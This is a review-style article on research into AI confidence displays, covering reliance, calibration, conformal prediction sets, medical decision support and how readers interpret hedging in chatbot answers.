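Many systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. For example, software names the probable cause of damage, a weather service forecasts a frost, or an alarm reports a fault. Showing a confidence percentage next to the advice helps only if it improves the person's decision. Even an accurate percentage doesn't guarantee a better decision, so researchers test these displays on people.

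### Trust, reliance and accuracy

In the usual experiment, a participant studies a case, gives an answer, sees the system's advice and then gives a final answer. Some participants see only the system's answer, and others also see its confidence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people choose when to follow AI advice. Twenty used this sequence, and four showed the advice together with the case. Asking for a first answer lets researchers see what the advice changed, but it also makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice.

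These experiments measure up to three outcomes. *Trust* is a person's attitude toward the system, usually measured with ratings. *Reliance* is whether the person adopts the system's output. *Decision accuracy* is how often the final answer is right.

Suppose a clerk and the claims software each judge the same 100 claims. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 10. Only the software is right on 20, and only the clerk is right on the other 10. The clerk alone therefore gets 70 right, and the software alone gets 80. The table compares two hypothetical confidence displays.

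| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's trust rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Clerk switches to the software's answer when only the software is right | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Clerk switches to the software's answer when only the clerk is right | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Final answers right | 83 | 79 |

Display B produces more trust and more reliance than display A but fewer right answers. With display B, the clerk does worse than the software would alone, because most of the extra reliance is *over-reliance*, adopting the output when it is wrong. A single count of how often people follow the advice would not show this, so researchers often report separately how often people switch to the system's answer when only the system is right (75% for display A, 90% for B) and how often they keep their own answer when only they are right (80% for A, 10% for B).

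People's confidence in their own answers can also rise without any gain in accuracy. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel. Participants got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence on a five-point scale hardly changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. A developer who measured only confidence would have wrongly concluded that the explanation helped.

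### Weather forecasts and alarms

Weather researchers were testing probability displays before AI advice became common. In an experiment by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, participants could spend a virtual budget on salting roads when they expected a freezing night, and they paid a penalty if they left the road unsalted and it froze. According to the summary in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, participants who saw the probability of temperatures below 32°F made more accurate decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a forecast low.

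A single forecast temperature doesn't tell people the chance of frost, which they need to decide whether to salt. Suppose salt costs 1,000 and the penalty for not salting before a frost is 6,000. Salting is then worthwhile above a 17% chance of frost. A forecast low of 34°F could go with a 10% chance or a 35% chance, and only the second justifies the salt. Joslyn and LeClerc also tested plain advice on whether to salt. The advice alone did not improve decisions, but participants did best when they had both the advice and the probability.

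The task suited probabilities well because the event was precisely defined, the costs were known, and participants had no weather information of their own to weigh against the forecast. A doctor or a claims handler usually has information beyond the system's output.

There was much less evidence on uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge. In 2019, van der Bles and colleagues knew of no systematic research on how telling people about such uncertainty affects their decisions. They describe one suggestive experiment, by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, in which students considered a holiday offer. Students who didn't yet know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book than those who knew, and were willing to pay a small sum to postpone the choice. A display that emphasises missing knowledge may therefore lead people to wait, which is sensible only if the information will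 arrive in time, for example if the plumber's report will come before the frost.

When dangerous events are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose a monitoring system checks a machine 1,000 times, and a real fault is present in 20 of those checks. The alarm catches 18 of the faults but also sounds on 5% of the other 980 checks, giving 49 false alarms. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are real, and an operator busy with other work may start to ignore them.

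A *likelihood alarm* has more than one level. Of the 67 alarms above, the system might mark 16 as "warning", of which 12 are real (75%), and 51 as "caution", of which 6 are real (12%). The operator can then respond to warnings immediately and check cautions when time allows. This helps the operator divide attention better, although the system detects nothing new.

Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested graded alarms in *Likelihood alarm displays* (1988). Participants had to keep a moving target on track while judging whether a set of numbers indicated a signal. An automated monitor indicated how likely a signal was, using colours or synthetic speech. The graded alarms could improve how participants divided their attention without necessarily adding to their mental load. The benefit depends on the person having something else to do, because someone whose only job is to check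 each alarm gains less from knowing which to check first.

### Percentages from classifiers

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, 2020) reports an influential early test of showing users an AI's estimated probability that its prediction is correct. Participants used census data to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Seeing the probability helped them trust the AI more when it was likely to be right and less when it was likely to be wrong, but it did not make their final decisions more accurate.

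Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suggest that people may have had too little knowledge that the AI lacked. Suppose the claims software gives 55% confidence on 100 claims and gets 55 right. A clerk who decides these claims alone gains nothing if the clerk also gets 55 right. If the clerk has visited the houses and gets 75 right, deciding alone produces 20 more correct decisions. People can use a confidence figure to decide when to look elsewhere for an answer, so it helps only if they have a better source than the AI for those cases.

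Newer experiments have not shown a reliable gain from percentages either. In a second study, Cohen and colleagues split 100 people into groups of 20 and gave each person ten hard visual puzzles. The AI was right on six of the ten.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% |
| AI's answer, alone or with one of three additions | 53.5–60.5% |
| AI's answer with a probability for every option | 60.5% |
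| Automatic rule using the same probabilities | 69.5% |

The group with probabilities had the highest accuracy of the four that had AI help, but the differences among those four could easily be due to chance. The last row shows the accuracy that the researchers calculated would have resulted if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI's top two probabilities were far apart, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. They did this calculation after the experiment, so 69.5% may be optimistic. Still, it suggests that the probabilities contained useful information that participants didn't fully use.

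Cohen and colleagues then tested 80 people on logic questions from the American law school entrance test. Accuracy was 48.5% when people saw only the AI's answer and 47.0% when they also saw probabilities. A written explanation from the AI raised accuracy to 72.5%, the only result above the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Readers can check a verbal argument for gaps, which they can't do with a percentage. But on the visual puzzles, people with written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those with probabilities, although this difference could be due to chance.

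These experiments are an imperfect test of calibrated confidence. The researchers picked questions so that the AI would get exactly four in ten wrong, and the probabilities may have been less accurate on those questions than on a typical set.

### When calibrated confidence misleads

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that even a perfectly calibrated confidence figure can lead a sensible person to the wrong decision. They consider yes/no decisions by someone who forms their own confidence before seeing the AI's, and they assume that raising either confidence never makes this person less inclined to say yes. That assumption seems hard to dispute. For example, a doctor who would treat a patient when both she and the AI are 70% sure of a benefit should also treat when both are 80% sure.

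This can fail. In one example, software estimates the chance of a flood for each of 1,000 claims, and a clerk either doubts or suspects a flood before seeing the estimate.

| Software's estimate | Clerk doubts a flood | Clerk suspects a flood |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 floods in 400 claims | 120 floods in 400 claims |
| 60% | 90 floods in 100 claims | 30 floods in 100 claims |

The software is calibrated. Floods caused 160 of the 800 claims in the first row (20%) and 120 of the 200 in the second (60%). The clerk's suspicion is also somewhat informative, since floods caused 30% of the claims where the clerk suspected one and 26% of the others.

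If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best policy is to record a flood only when the software gives 60% and the clerk *doubts* it, which gets 800 claims right. No sensible clerk would discover this policy, because it means rejecting a flood when both the clerk and the software point to one. The best policy consistent with the clerk's common sense is to record a flood whenever the software gives 60%, which gets 760 right. It does worse because most claims in the bottom right cell, where both point to a flood, are not floods. Perhaps burst pipes leave the most dramatic photographs, and these raise the estimates of both the clerk and the software.

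Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI's confidence *aligned* with the person's if the true chance of the event never falls when both confidences rise. Under perfect alignment, some common-sense policy is also the best one. A developer can move toward alignment by calibrating the software separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. In the example, the software would first ask for the clerk's view, then show 10% or 90% to a clerk who doubts a flood and 30% to one who suspects it. A clerk who records a flood whenever the software shows more than 50% would now get all 800 right.

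The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested how much alignment matters in practice, using a card game with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They stated their confidence, saw the AI's probability that the card was red, and could then revise their guess. Each correct guess earned 12 pence.

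The AI's figures were calibrated by design. For each figure, half of the piles contained more red cards than it implied and half contained fewer. The researchers changed the alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the badly aligned group, participants tended to see too few of the red cards in piles with extra red, so a participant who leaned toward red was often looking at a pile with fewer red cards than the AI's figure implied.

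When a participant's first guess was not the best one, the two better-aligned groups reached the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than the badly aligned group. But the groups had also seen different samples of cards, so alignment was not the only difference. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because its cards were chosen in the same misleading way as the badly aligned group's, but the AI's figures were recalibrated for different levels of human confidence. Recalibration cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 but improved final guesses by only about 2 points.

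Alignment may also make an AI easier to learn from. A person with 4 levels of confidence who meets 13 AI confidence figures faces 52 combinations. Each may need its own rule without alignment, but under perfect alignment the person needs only one cut-off for each of the 4 levels, such as "when I'm fairly doubtful, say red only if the AI is above 70%". *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that with *h* human levels, *b* AI figures and *T* decisions, the total loss while learning can be at least proportional to √(*hbT*). Under perfect alignment, a suitable method can keep it to about √(*hT* log *T*), however many figures the AI uses.

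On data from the card game and from an earlier study with 471 people and four tasks, methods that exploit alignment learned with smaller losses in every case except the prediction of incomes from census data, where the true chance did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence. All the learners were algorithms replaying old decisions, and nobody has yet shown that people learn faster in the same way. The algorithms also received the right answer every time, whereas a claims clerk may never find out what caused the damage.

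### When people copy the AI's confidence

Comparing a person's confidence with the AI's works best if the two are independent, but people's confidence drifts toward the confidence the AI displays. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted incomes in three rounds of 40 cases, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average stated confidence was 80.4%. The participants were right about 64% of the time.

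In the second round, participants' confidence in their own first answers moved closer to the AI's average confidence. It stayed closer in the third round, when the AI was gone. The effect did not clearly depend on whether the AI advised participants, shared the decision with them or made it while they watched. Immediate feedback on whether each answer was right weakened the effect, and with feedback the third round no longer differed significantly from the first.

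This drift was harmful for most participants. In the second round, 201 of the 270 were already more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, so moving toward 80% made them more overconfident. More accurate participants were slightly more confident in the first round, but not in later rounds. The experiment had no group that worked without an AI throughout, so practice may explain part of the change. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because some participants who started out more confident than the AI became less confident.

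A clerk who changes their answer from "burst pipe" to the software's "flood" should also adopt much of the software's confidence. But clerks should not become more confident in their own unaided judgement because the software reports high confidence in its answer. If a clerk does this and reports 80% confidence on every claim, neither the insurer nor the software can use that figure to determine when the clerk's judgement deserves more weight. The software should therefore record the clerk's confidence before showing its own, and the insurer should tell clerks whether their earlier judgements were correct.

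### Deliberately uncalibrated displays

If people don't use calibrated confidence figures well, a developer might change the figures to suit the people. Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou argue for this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022). They used data from earlier participants to model how people respond to AI advice, then worked out which displayed confidence would lead to the best final answers. Often this meant showing the AI as more confident than it was. The altered figures improved people's final judgements across four tasks. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez developed their theory partly to explain this result.

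One way it can happen is that people give too little weight to advice. Suppose a clerk is 70% sure of a burst pipe, the software gives a flood 80%, and the clerk gives his own estimate twice the weight of the software's. The clerk's final probability for the pipe is

(2 × 0.70 + 1 × 0.20) / 3 ≈ 0.53,

so he keeps his answer. If the software displays 95% for the flood instead, the result is (1.40 + 0.05)/3 ≈ 0.48, and he switches. If the software is usually right in such disagreements, the false figure produces better decisions.

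The objection is that 95% is untrue, and some readers will not discount it. A supervisor who waives the plumber's report only above 90% confidence would pay this claim, expecting at most one such payment in ten to be wrong when the actual rate is one in five. An actuary who uses the stored figures would make the same kind of error in every total. The clerk has not agreed to be steered this way, and may notice over time that "95%" is right only 80% of the time and discount it further, which would require an even larger exaggeration.

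The recalibrated figures in the flood example also change what the clerk sees, but they still mean what the clerk thinks they mean. A clerk who doubts that a flood caused a claim sees 90% instead of 60%, and floods did cause 90% of such claims.

A developer who wants clerks to give the software more weight can openly show them why, for example with the message "80% flood. When clerks disagreed with the software on similar claims, the software was right 74 times in 100." This may persuade fewer people than raising the displayed probability to 95%, but it leaves the probability unchanged for everyone else who uses it.

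### Showing a set of answers

A display can also show a prediction set instead of a single answer, where a larger set means the system is less sure. The usual way to build one is *conformal prediction*. Suppose an insurer wants sets that contain the true cause of a claim 90% of the time and has 99 past claims with known causes.

1. For each past claim, the software takes the probability it gave to the true cause and subtracts it from 1. If it gave a flood 0.80 and it was a flood, the score is 0.20. A high score means the truth surprised the software.
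2. It sorts the 99 scores from low to high and picks the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Say this score is 0.70.
3. For a new claim, it lists every cause whose score would be 0.70 or lower, which means every cause with a probability of at least 0.30.

If the system assigns 55% to a burst pipe, 35% to a flood and 10% to a roof leak, the set is "burst pipe or flood". If it assigns them 92%, 5% and 3%, the set is just "burst pipe".

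If the software's probabilities are poorly calibrated, the method produces larger sets, but they are no less reliable. As long as the new claim is of the same kind as the old ones, the score of its true cause is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest.

However, the 90% is an average across all claims, not a guarantee for each set. If 80% of claims are easy and their sets contain the truth 97% of the time, the average is 90% even if the sets for the other 20% contain it only 62% of the time. The guarantee also fails if the new claims differ from the old ones, as they would after an unusual storm.

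In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested conformal sets on 450 people. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classified a name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most probable answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. Everyone had to choose one answer.

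| Task | Model's first choice right | Right answer among its top three | Right answer in the conformal set | Average size of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

On all three tasks, people shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown three answers, even though the conformal sets contained the right answer slightly less often. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1%, compared with 55.4%. They weren't consistently faster. The accuracy advantage was greatest when the model was sure enough to give a single answer.

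On emotions and names, however, the model's first choice was right more often than people who had its help. Anyone who had always picked that choice would have scored 67.2% on emotions. Participants couldn't do this because the researchers didn't show them the model's ranking or probabilities. The experiment shows that sets of varying size worked better than sets of three. It didn't compare them with an ordinary confidence display, since no group saw a single answer with a percentage.

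A more general problem, according to Hullman and colleagues, is that the best use of a prediction set is "underdefined". People can use a calibrated probability directly in an expected-loss calculation, but a set doesn't show which of its entries is more credible, so they must invent a way to use it. In earlier research, some participants formed their own opinion and then checked whether it was in the set, while others considered only the answers in the set.

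These habits can lead to different decisions. With the costs from the earlier insurance example, a clerk who already favours "burst pipe" enters it because it is in the set, with an expected loss of 750. A clerk who treats both entries as equally likely compares an expected loss of 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,000 for "burst pipe" with 0.5 × 400 = 200 for "flood", and enters "flood". The software's own probabilities also favour "flood", so the second clerk's cruder use of the set leads to the better entry. Printing the probabilities inside the set, as in "burst pipe 55%, flood 35%", removes most of this ambiguity.

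A set of possible answers can't be the final output when the next step accepts only one value, such as a triage level or a database code, but it can still help if a person reads it before choosing the value. A large set, such as a list of eight possible causes, is of little use to anyone in a hurry because it mainly shows that the software is uncertain.

### Evidence from medicine

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices. Professionals could respond differently to confidence displays because they know more, face more serious consequences and may have firmer habits.

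Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, tested an uncertainty display with nine physicians. Their model outlines infected tissue on spinal scans, and surgeons use the outlines to plan how much tissue to remove. The researchers ran slightly different versions of the model on the same scan to find where its output was uncertain, then coloured those areas. Each physician reviewed 30 scans, half with the coloured map and half without.

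| | Outline only | Outline and uncertainty map |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

The study didn't measure whether the physicians made more accurate decisions. They rated the outlines but didn't correct them or plan an operation. The higher quality rating is a reason for caution, because the map didn't change any outline. Ten of the 30 scans had been chosen for their poor outlines, and a useful map should lower trust in those while raising it in the good ones. The reported averages can't show whether it did. The map marked the faulty area in four of five cases where the AI had clearly failed, but the paper doesn't report how often the physicians noticed.

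The model made more errors in cases where the map showed more uncertainty, misclassifying 2.1% of the image points in the least uncertain third of cases and 18.4% in the most uncertain third. But with the cut-off that the researchers recommend, about one in ten of the cases marked as reliable had a poor outline. A physician who reviews those cases faster could miss the error.

An experiment on strep throat had almost the opposite result. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) describes how 121 clinicians judged remote patients using either a familiar clinical score or an AI. The AI improved their predictions, but they trusted it less than the score. They also ordered more confirmatory tests for patients whose result was negative, at a rate of 0.45 with an AI display that included information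 about the AI's performance, compared with 0.30 with the score. The AI's advice was always correct in this experiment, so following it more often could only help, and the extra tests were unnecessary. In practice, AI advice is sometimes wrong, and some of those tests would be worth doing.

Laypeople often follow wrong advice, but experts may ignore good advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an online experiment in which dermatologists kept their own correct judgement in 487 of 569 cases where the AI was wrong. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). The AI's advice therefore corrected 139 decisions and made 82 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 57. If they had switched in half of the 1,384 cases and still rejected wrong advice as often, the net gain would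 have been 610.

Experience also affects how well doctors recognize wrong estimates. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which 20 doctors training in breast imaging received both sound and wrong estimates of cancer risk. Beginners, who most need help judging a case, gave the wrong estimates a median confidence of 3 out of 5, while advanced trainees gave them 1. The odds of going along with a wrong estimate were about 90% lower for advanced trainees.

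Doctors' confidence can change more readily than their diagnoses, and higher confidence is an improvement only when the diagnosis is right. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms before and after seeing an AI's assessment. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, mostly upward. No group reread the images without the AI, so some of these changes may come simply from looking twice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, the confidence of primary care physicians and medical students rose from 3.9 to 4.2 on a six-point scale when they had AI support.

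AI advice can make real diagnoses more accurate. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports that an AI corrected 4.1% of inexperienced doctors' diagnoses and wrongly overturned 1.5%, a net gain of 2.6 points. This gain measures the benefit of the AI's answers. To measure what a confidence display adds, researchers have to compare doctors who see the same answers with and without the display.

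Duan and colleagues came close to such a test, since their physicians reviewed outlines with and without the map. If the physicians had also corrected each outline, comparing their versions with an expert's would have shown whether the map improved their work. Researchers would need to report results for good and bad outlines separately, because time saved on the good ones could hide missed errors in the bad ones.

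## How people read confidence in chatbot answers

The displays in the previous section put a figure next to a short answer, but a chatbot usually replies in paragraphs, so readers look for signs of confidence in the text itself. Suppose a claims handler asks an assistant about a damaged house and gets this reply: "A burst pipe behind the kitchen wall caused the damage. The policy covers escape of water, with an excess of 500. The customer should dry the wall before repairs begin." All of it sounds equally sure, although the assistant may have read the excess in the policy and guessed the cause from photographs.

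A single confidence figure for a reply that makes several claims is ambiguous, because it could mean the share of claims that are true or the chance that the whole reply is right. If an assistant makes 20 claims in every reply and exactly 17 are true each time, the share is 85% but the chance is zero.

### What readers infer from the text

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between a model's confidence and readers' impressions of it. In their first experiment, 122 people in the United States read answers with explanations from one of three older models and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The participants saw no confidence figures. The researchers calculated the models' own confidence from token probabilities.

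| Model and type of question | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers did only slightly better than chance. The models' explanations left out most of what their probabilities showed.

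Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers spread the questions across levels of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and readers who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. This doesn't explain why readers had such trouble telling good answers from bad ones, since a wide range of difficulty should have made that easier.

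In a second experiment with 179 people, each increase in the length of an explanation made readers more confident in the answer. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, the short ones had 24 to 34, and the briefest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The added length did not make readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest replies.

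Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound more confident than the model is. People tend to prefer long, detailed answers, so training on their preferences may reward persuasive text. A model may also produce whatever text best fits the answer it has already given. They tested neither idea. If the second is right, it matters especially for forced outputs, because an assistant that had to pick "burst pipe" would then write an explanation supporting that answer.

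People who deliberately look for doubtful passages use other clues. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 daily users of language models to think aloud while marking uncertain parts of long answers. Exact dates, numbers and names often made them suspicious, as did vague wording, contradictions and densely packed details. They tended to doubt the whole text when they knew little about the topic. These clues are sensible, but exactness doesn't show whether a date is correct, because invented dates look just as exact.

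### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Readers respond to plain expressions of doubt. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants gave the lowest estimates after reading "I am not sure", higher ones after "I am somewhat sure", and the highest after "I am sure".

The researchers then simulated an assistant whose wording follows its confidence. They used two thresholds to divide the models' confidence into low, medium and high, and kept only the ratings where the explanation's wording happened to match that level. For example, they dropped a rating if the model's confidence was low but the explanation began "I am sure". In the remaining ratings, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and separated right from wrong answers better than with the original explanations.

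The phrases that participants saw in this experiment had no connection to the model's confidence, so participants had no chance to learn to rely on "not sure" as a warning. The effect could be larger with an assistant that always matches its wording to its confidence, because its users would have that chance.

Wording that matched the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39%. They could tell which answers were doubtful but didn't know enough to give better ones. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy gave the same explanation for the weak effect of percentages.

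The exact phrase matters too. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2024) examined how expressions of uncertainty affect people's reliance on language models. According to the summary in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance when the model was wrong, but "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Perhaps readers take the impersonal phrase to mean that experts disagree, while "I'm not sure" clearly refers to this answer. Developers have to test the exact phrase they plan to use, since a phrase with a similar meaning may work less well.

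#### Reliance in other languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied reliance more directly in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They showed bilingual participants a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". Participants then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. Each person did this in English and in one of French, German or Japanese. There were 45 participants for each language pair.

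To estimate the risk that someone relies on a confident wrong answer, the researchers separately measured how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used a strongly confident phrase, then multiplied that rate by how often people relied on such answers.

| Language | People rely on a confident phrase | GPT-4o is wrong when it uses one | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
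| German | 62% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

The last column is a rough estimate, because it assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often and its two factors come from different sets of questions. A high rate in the first column doesn't necessarily mean people are making a mistake. If confident answers are right 85% of the time and looking things up takes effort, relying on most of them can be sensible.

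The Japanese results show why adding more hedges may not help. GPT-4o used weak phrases in 59% of its Japanese answers, far more than in English. But the same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is so common in Japanese that they read less into it. Japanese speakers gave lower confidence ratings in the study by Terranova and colleagues, but the two findings are compatible because someone can think a phrase expresses modest confidence and still rely on the answer.

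Rathi and colleagues report that people rely on plain statements with no sign of confidence, such as "The answer is...", even more than on explicitly confident ones. Language models rarely express their confidence unless a prompt asks them to, so most users see mainly plain statements.

### When readers stop abstaining

A fluent answer can also affect whether people are willing to leave a question open. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total, who were asked difficult questions and could always decline to answer. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* reports that the questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers designed the questions so that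 the AI's advice was wrong.

When participants had access to an AI, their "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% and their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, but their confidence nearly doubled, according to *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026). If the first two figures are shares of all questions, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%.

The fall in accuracy is weak evidence about everyday use, because the advice was deliberately wrong, whereas much of the advice an AI normally gives is right. The fall in "I don't know" answers is more informative, because people were free to abstain and many would have done so without the AI. It made no difference whether they asked for the advice or simply saw it on the screen.

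When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants sought and followed less AI advice. They also declined to answer more often, though still much less often than people without the AI. An assistant that must always answer can therefore lead people to adopt its forced answer even when they are free to leave the question open. These comparisons between people with and without AI advice can't show how much a visible sign of doubt would have helped.

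### Labels, percentages and sources

A chatbot can also display confidence next to its text. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested this on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some answers were right and others wrong. The answer appeared alone or with one of these additions:

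- a "high" or "low" confidence label
- the same information in a more noticeable bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources and a sentence expressing high or low confidence

The effects were small. Participants who saw a confidence level rated accuracy at an average of 3.77 out of 5 when the level was high and 3.62 when it was low, a difference of about a sixth of the typical spread in ratings. The format of the confidence level made no significant difference to these ratings, even though "30%" is a much stronger warning than "low".

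Participants did not recognise errors well on their own either, rating right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63. One wrong answer advised watering a snake plant every day, and another gave the maximum daily dose of labetalol as 7,400 mg, where the correct answer gave 2,400 mg.

Once the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, correctness had a very large effect on trust, and the type of display no longer affected it. On average, trust fell by 0.57 points among those who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors are especially damaging to trust. But high confidence had raised people's initial impressions, so part of the larger drop may reflect a higher starting point.

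This experiment measured perceptions, not decisions. Participants didn't have to choose a dose or water a plant, and they couldn't open links because they saw only screenshots. People might pay more attention to "30%" if they had something to lose, or they might learn to ignore it after seeing it many times.

#### What people think the percentage means

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had double-checked its answer. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

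Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but the reading can affect what someone does. A claims handler who thinks "85%" means "already checked" has no reason to call the plumber, while one who reads it as a 15% chance of error might. A developer can avoid some of this confusion by stating what the number means, for example "When the assistant is this sure about a cause of damage, it is wrong about 15 times in 100."

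#### Sources as a sign of confidence

In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by the same researchers, asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways to verify an answer. Searching online and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common.

Sources can increase trust even if nobody opens them. In the screenshot experiment, people who saw source icons initially trusted the chatbot slightly more than those who saw percentages, although they couldn't open the sources and the icons also appeared with wrong answers. Interviewees valued sources as proof but admitted they might not click them when in a hurry.

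Warren and colleagues summarise a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in their answers. People who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on the AI, though they still relied on it too much at times. A link is therefore useful mainly to people who open it. Showing the relevant sentence from the source next to the claim, as several interviewees requested, would make checking easier and help people notice when a real source doesn't support the claim.

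### Where the doubt appears in the answer

Developers can show uncertainty for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for individual words. Villavicencio and colleagues compared these options in a study of 192 people, none of whom worked in medicine. Participants answered eight difficult yes/no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four. They could open links in the AI's answer or search the web before deciding.

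One group of 48 saw no indication of uncertainty, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

| Where uncertainty appeared | Final answers that agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer, from 1 to 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
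| Nowhere | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Steps of the reasoning | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people significantly more or less accurate. A score for the whole answer made them less confident in their own answers but did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI.

Shaded words increased agreement with the AI whether it was right or wrong. On right answers, agreement rose from 82.7% in the group that saw no uncertainty to 88.6% in the group that saw shading. On wrong answers, it rose from 51.7% to 57.3%. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so the gain and the loss cancelled out. People may have agreed more because shading a few words makes the rest of the text look safe.

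The shading came from token probabilities, so it could mark a phrase just because other wordings were also likely, and miss a wrong date that the model had given a high probability. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others found it distracting.

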